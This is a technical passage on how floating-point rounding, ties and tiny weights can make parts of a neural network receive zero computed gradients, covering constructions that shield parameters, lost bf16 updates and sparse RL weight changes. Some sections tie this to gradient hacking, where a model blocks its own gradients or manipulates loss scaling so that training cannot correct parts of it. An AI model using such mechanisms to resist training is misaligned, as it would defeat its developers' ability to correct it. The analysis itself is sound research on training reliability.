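| Max pooling, first element or even split, VGG11 | Batches | 100% | 46.67% | 0% |

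The differences vanish at 64 bits, even though identical pixels still produce ties, because for many of these ties the derivative is the same however the tie is broken. For example, if four numbers all equal 1.4·t, where t is a weight, the derivative of their maximum with respect to t is 1.4 whether the first element gets the whole slope or each gets a quarter (4 × 0.35). This is the sum rule again, except that the tied elements share the same weight, so it makes no difference how the slope is divided between them. In 32-bit arithmetic, Boustany's two programs still disagreed by about 0.00000006, purely because of rounding.

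The choice of rule does matter when different quantities tie. For the numbers t, 2t, 3t and 4t, which are all zero at t = 0, the first-element rule gives a slope of 1 with respect to t, and the even split gives 2.5. Boustany uses "compensation zone" for the places where the rules disagree only because of rounding, and "bifurcation zone" for the places where they disagree even in exact arithmetic.

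Both kinds of disagreement showed up in a smaller network, LeNet-5, on MNIST at 32 bits. In 98.78% of cases the difference was close to the precision of the number format. In the remaining 1.22% it was much larger, typically around 0.001.

Boustany then trained networks with a mixture of the two rules, controlled by a number β. The slope is (1 − β) times the first-element rule plus β times the even split. At β = 0 the first tied element gets the whole slope, and at β = 1 the split is even. Values above 1 exaggerate the difference between the rules. For four tied elements and β = 10,000, the first gets a slope of −7,499 and each of the others gets 2,500. These still add up to 1, as the sum rule requires.

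VGG11 trained normally on CIFAR-10 with β up to 100 at 16 bits and up to 1,000 at 32 bits. At β = 10,000, 32-bit training could become unstable and lose accuracy, though batch normalization or Adam helped stabilize it. Choosing between β = 0 and β = 1, the values someone might actually use, had no visible effect on test accuracy. Tests with LeNet-5 on MNIST and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 gave similar results, as did three runs of ResNet50 on ImageNet with mixed 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic.

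These experiments and the ones on ReLU compared one slope rule with another. They show that kinks and ties in ordinary image networks rarely affect accuracy. They did not test for shielded components, and a component that received no gradient under either rule would not have appeared in the results.

The experiments are also becoming dated. They used image networks from before 2021, and many language models now use smooth activation functions such as GELU. Number formats have also changed. The 16-bit format bf16 has the same range as a 32-bit float but keeps only about two or three decimal digits, and some training uses 8-bit formats, which have at most 256 values.

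*Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (2026) studies networks in which every operation rounds its result. In exact arithmetic, the gradient leaving a network's backward pass is proportional to the gradient entering it. The paper proves that this proportionality no longer holds with rounding, and that a network's values and computed gradients can then be chosen almost independently of each other.

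## Rounding and networks whose computed gradient is zero

Rounding can make a computed gradient zero where there is no kink or tie, so it can shield a component even in a network of smooth functions. It can also erase a correct, nonzero update when the software stores the new weight.

A floating-point number has a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent, much like 6.02 × 10²³ in decimal notation. The number of digits limits how close together two numbers can be, and the exponent limits how small a number can get:

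| Format | Significant bits | Gap between 1 and the next smaller number | Smallest positive number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (fp32) | 24 | 0.00000006 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| bf16 | 8 | 0.0039 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| 16-bit half precision (fp16) | 11 | 0.00049 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 8-bit E4M3 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.002 |

After each operation, the computer rounds the exact result to the nearest number in the format. If a nonzero result rounds to zero, it underflows.

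### Underflow in the backward pass

Underflow makes floating-point multiplication non-associative, so the order of multiplications matters. In fp16, 0.0001 × 0.0001 is 10⁻⁸, which rounds to zero, so (0.0001 × 0.0001) × 10,000 is 0, but 0.0001 × (0.0001 × 10,000) is about 0.0001.

Backpropagation multiplies by the same factors as the forward pass, but in the opposite order. Take the program

y = 0.0001 · (0.0001 · (10,000 · x))

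with x = 1. The forward pass computes 10,000, then 1, then about 0.0001, which is correct. The backward pass starts at the output with a slope of 1 and multiplies by 0.0001 twice before it gets to the 10,000. The signal underflows on the second multiplication, and AD returns a slope of 0 for x. This happens whenever the slope arriving from the loss is below about 3.

Multiplication alone makes a weak shield, though, because the largest fp16 number, 65,504, limits how far the forward pass can scale x up before scaling it down again. If x is around 1 and a slope of 1 underflows to zero in the backward pass, the true slope of the whole chain is at most about 0.002. The component that computes x then has little influence on y, a limit that doesn't apply to additions.

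### A sum that hides a parameter

Consider the function

h(w) = w − ((w + 10⁸) − 10⁸)

In exact arithmetic, h(w) is always 0. But in fp32, the numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so adding any w between −4 and 4 to 10⁸ gives 10⁸ again. The outer bracket is then 0, and h(w) = w. AD gives each addition a slope of 1, so it computes the derivative of h as 1 − 1 = 0.

With w = 2 and a target of 3, the squared error is 1 and the computed slope is 0, although w = 3 would reduce the error to 0. The parameter is shielded everywhere between −4 and 4, not just at one point as with ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

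The same trick breaks the sum rule for tied copies, under which their slopes must add up to the rate at which the output changes. Let C(a, b) = h((a + b)/2). If both copies equal t, the output is t, which changes at rate 1, but AD returns a slope of 0 for each copy. In exact arithmetic, the program would compute a constant function, and AD's slopes are correct for that function. Rounding makes the forward pass compute a different function.

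This kind of shield is sensitive to the number format. In 64-bit arithmetic, h(w) is almost exactly 0, so the parameter loses its influence on the output.

### Choosing values and gradients separately

The function h is a simplified version of a device in a much more general proof. In *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, Sejun Park, Yeachan Park and Geonho Hwang prove that for any choice of output at each input and any separate choice of gradient at each input, some network computes exactly those outputs while AD returns exactly those gradients. Such a network exists for every number of layers from seven up.

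The theorem covers six activation functions, including ReLU, GELU, sigmoid and tanh. It holds for every input up to an eighth of the largest number the format can represent, or a quarter for sigmoid and tanh. The gradient must be zero wherever the derivative passed back from the loss is zero. The theorem applies to fp32, fp64 and bf16, and a version with more layers covers the 8-bit formats.

The chosen gradient can be zero everywhere, in which case five layers are enough. With ReLU, the gradient is then zero for every finite slope passed back from the loss. With sigmoid in bf16, the proof covers slopes of up to 64.

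The gradient can also be zero for some inputs and normal for others. This effect is similar to the masks in gradient routing, but it comes from the network's weights and needs no change to the training code. In a deeper network, with at least 567 layers in fp32, the gradient can depend on the arriving slope as well, so the network could pass on small slopes and block large ones. The only restriction is that reversing the sign of the arriving slope reverses the sign of the gradient.

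Park, Park and Hwang suggest that manipulated gradients could protect a network against attackers who use gradients to find inputs that fool it. One idea from the 2021 EleutherAI discussion of gradient hacking was that a model might round its gradients to zero while still passing a few bits of information forwards. Park, Park and Hwang's theorem implies that such networks exist for almost any function a computer can represent.

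### How the construction works

The network has two halves that run side by side, and the last layer adds their outputs. One half produces the chosen outputs and has a gradient of zero. The other always outputs zero but produces the chosen gradient. In outline, the zero-gradient half works as follows:

1. For every representable input, a small subnetwork acts as an indicator. It outputs one value for that input and a different value for all others.
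2. The next layers multiply the indicator by tiny weights. The backward pass multiplies by the same weights, so its signal underflows.
3. These layers also add constants that bring the indicator back to full size. Adding a constant has slope 1, so it doesn't affect the backward signal.
4. The last layer turns each indicator into the chosen output for its input and adds the results.

In exact arithmetic, the third step would be impossible, because adding the same constant to two numbers doesn't change the difference between them. With rounding it can. Imagine a format with two significant decimal digits and an indicator that is either 0 or 1:

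| Operation | Indicator off | Indicator on |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| × 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| + 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| + 1 | 1.045, rounded to 1.0 | 1.055, rounded to 1.1 |
| − 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| + 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| + 10 | 10.45, rounded to 10 | 10.55, rounded to 11 |
| − 10 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence returns the indicator to its starting value, but AD computes a slope of 0.01 for the whole sequence. In fp32, a slope of 1 underflows to zero after passing through 23 layers like this. With weights of 10⁻³⁰, two layers are enough.

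The detailed proof gets its zero gradient in a different way, which resembles h. It uses two identical copies of each indicator and subtracts one from the other. Before the subtraction, rounding turns one copy into a constant, so the result still depends on the other copy. In the backward pass, the copies receive equal and opposite slopes, which cancel in the layers that feed both. Here redundancy does help protect a component, but only together with rounding.

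Park, Park and Hwang implemented both halves for ReLU and found that they worked as the proof predicts.

### Would the block survive training?

The theorem is about gradients with respect to a network's inputs. We can use it for shielding by placing such a network as a block inside a larger one. Everything upstream that affects the loss only through the block then gets a gradient of zero. This includes both copies of a tied component, whatever value they share, so the sum rule doesn't hold in rounded arithmetic. The theorems about networks with separate biases also assume exact arithmetic, so they don't exclude such a block.

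There are several practical obstacles. Many networks have skip connections, which carry values around a layer, and gradients can return along the same route. The block also needs an indicator for every representable input, which means about 64,500 for a single bf16 number, 4.2 billion for a single fp32 number, and 10⁴⁸ for ten bf16 numbers. The layers of a language model usually pass thousands of numbers to each other. A simple block can be far smaller, as the function h is, but h needs constants of around 10⁸, and trained weights are usually well below 1.

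The proof also assumes that the computer adds the terms in a fixed order and rounds after each addition. Graphics processors often add them in blocks and at higher precision, which could change the result.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them or leave them unchanged. The paper doesn't discuss how the block's own weights would change, but one can infer this from the formulas. The slope for a weight is the backward signal multiplied by the activation that the weight acts on. For each input, one indicator is on, and the last-layer weights that act on it receive a nonzero slope whenever the loss has a nonzero slope. Training can therefore correct the block's output for that input without changing anything upstream.

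The tiny weights in the underflow version are especially fragile. Suppose two consecutive layers have weights of 10⁻³⁰, the activations are 1 and the slope arriving from the loss is −2. The weight nearer the output gets a slope of −2, because the signal has not yet passed through a tiny weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step raises that weight from 10⁻³⁰ to 0.02. If the arriving slope stays about the same, the next step raises the other weight to about 0.0004, and the backward signal then no longer underflows.

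The version with canceling copies has a similar weakness. We can write h with trainable constants as

v₁·w − ((v₂·w + b₁) + b₂)

where v₁ = v₂ = 1, b₁ = 10⁸ and b₂ = −10⁸. With w = 2, a target of 3 and a learning rate of 0.01, the first step changes the constants as follows:

| Parameter | Computed slope of the loss | Value after one fp32 step |
|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | 2 |
| v₁ | −4 | 1.04 |
| v₂ | 4 | 0.96 |
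| b₁ | 2 | 10⁸ |
| b₂ | 2 | −10⁸ |

The two large constants don't change, because the nearest floating-point numbers are 8 away and a change of 0.02 is lost to rounding. But v₁ and v₂ are no longer equal, so the slopes along the two routes to w don't cancel. On the second step, w gets a slope of about −0.15 and starts to train.

The shield would last if v₁ and v₂ were fixed at 1, since rounding would keep erasing the updates to b₁ and b₂. It would also last if all the parameters were in bf16 and the learning rate were 0.0001, because the updates to v₁ and v₂ would then be 0.0004, which is too small to change a bf16 weight of 1.

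### Updates that rounding erases

Rounding also erases small updates in ordinary networks, even when the gradient is nonzero. If a bf16 weight is 1 and each step should lower it by 0.0001, the result rounds from 0.9999 back to 1, because the next smaller bf16 number is about 0.9961. The weight is still 1 after ten thousand such steps, which should have brought it to 0.

*Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) studies this problem in models that control robots. Any update smaller than 1/512 of a bf16 weight has no effect, and for some weights the limit is as high as 1/256. The models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. AdamW scales its steps so that few are much larger than the learning rate, however large the gradient is. An update of 10⁻⁵ cannot change any weight with a magnitude above about 0.004. In the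 robot model SmolVLA, 88% of the weights in the part that chooses actions are above that limit.

In 9 of the 12 open codebases that Singh examined, a default or documented recipe stores the trainable weights in bf16 without a more precise copy. Five of the nine train only small added sets of weights, at learning rates large enough for the updates to survive rounding. In Singh's training runs without a more precise copy, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to bf16 weights at every check.

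Singh also measured the effect on performance, using simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. The model π0.5 succeeded 89.0% of the time without an fp32 copy and 97.7% with one. At a tenth of the default learning rate, the figures were 5.1% and 80.9%, although even the runs with the copy had not finished learning at that rate. The gap at the lower rate would have been hard to predict from the training loss, which fell to 0.25 without the copy and 0.19 with it.

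Many weights kept exactly the same value for an entire training run. In 40 public fine-tuned versions of SmolVLA, a median of 22% of the elements in six weight matrices were identical to the starting model. For a model trained from scratch, the figure was 0.1%. In two of the codebases, weight decay is a separate multiplication by a number very close to 1. Rounding erases this too, so weights without a gradient don't slowly shrink as they normally would.

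A higher learning rate can partly compensate for the increments that rounding suppresses. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that direct bf16 updates need larger learning rates for this reason.

### Sparse changes after reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported that reinforcement learning seemed to leave most of a language model unchanged. In the published models it compared, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters were the same before and after this stage of training, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the parameters were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps.

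Mukherjee and colleagues reported that 72% of the parameters in a model trained with the PRIME method were never updated, and another 8% received updates that canceled out. This would be a striking case of natural shielding if it meant that most parameters had a gradient of zero.

Their preferred explanation was that reinforcement learning uses text close to what the model already produces, so the parameters need little change. Supervised training on the model's own selected answers also left 91% of the parameters unchanged in one case. Preference training on less familiar text left only about 7% unchanged.

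Later measurements showed that the gradients are mostly nonzero. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. At each step, about 99% of the parameters received a nonzero gradient, but about 99% of the bf16 weights did not change.

Their setup keeps an fp32 master copy of each weight, rounds it to bf16 for the forward pass, and uses a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Near 0.01, neighboring bf16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight needs around ten full-sized steps in the same direction before its rounded value changes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found the same contrast, with more than 99.4% of the fp32 weights changing between updates but under 1% of the bf16 weights.

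Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in fp32. The models performed identically, but the sparsity disappeared. This is strong evidence against the idea that most of the network receives no gradient.

The original test, by Mukherjee and colleagues, could also miss real changes. It counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, but near 0.001, neighboring bf16 numbers are only about 0.000008 apart. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted any change in the stored number and still found that 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity.

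Zhu and colleagues argue that precision can't be the whole explanation, because common training software accumulates small changes in fp32. The arithmetic supports their argument. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, 400 full-sized steps in one direction would move a weight by 0.0012, about 40 times the change needed to alter the rounded value of a weight near 0.01. If the rounded value is the same after a whole run, the steps must have been much smaller than the learning rate or have mostly canceled out.

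They also found that training tends to change the same weights each time. In five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, the sets of changed weights in one block overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. They attribute this to the geometry of the starting model, and report that the overlap disappears after they rotate the model's weight matrices in a way that preserves its behavior.

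Rounding may explain some of this overlap, since small weights are easiest to change in bf16 and every run starts with the same small weights. The rotation test doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because rotating a matrix also changes which weights are small. Precision explains why so many weights appear unchanged after a single step, but the pattern over a whole run probably also depends on the model and on how reinforcement learning updates it.

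### Master weights, stochastic rounding and loss scaling

The usual remedy for lost updates is to keep an fp32 master copy of the weights. In the earlier example, the master copy starts at 1 and falls by 0.0001 each step. After 20 steps it is 0.998, which rounds to 0.9961 in bf16, so the weight used in the forward pass changes for the first time. In Singh's SmolVLA runs with an fp32 copy, at most 0.2% of the weights stayed unchanged in a step.

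Another option is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the nearer number more likely. A result of 0.9999 would become 0.9961 about once in 39 times and 1 otherwise. The average is exactly 0.9999, so many small steps would add up to the right total on average. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) tests this method alongside a compensated write based on Kahan summation, which saves each rounding error and adds it to the next update.

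These remedies don't help a parameter whose computed gradient is zero, because there is no update to preserve. The standard remedy for underflow in fp16 is loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large number before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same number afterwards. In the program with factors of 10,000, 0.0001 and 0.0001, a scale of 1,024 raises the signal after the two small factors from 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻⁵, which fp16 can represent. After the division, the computed slope for x is correct, at about 0.0001.

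Loss scaling has no effect on h. It makes both routes to w larger by the same factor, and they still cancel.

The 2021 discussion also raised the possibility of using loss scaling to interfere with training. Automatic loss scaling lowers the scale when a scaled gradient is too large for the format. A model with very large gradients in one place could therefore force the scale down and make small gradients elsewhere underflow. For example, a gradient of 1,000 limits the scale to about 65 in fp16. If the software uses powers of two, the scale falls to 64, and any gradient below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ becomes zero.

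The large gradient would keep the loss scale low only if it persisted while changing its own weight at every step. The component's gradients would also have to be extremely small already. Training in bf16 usually doesn't need loss scaling, because the format has a wide range.
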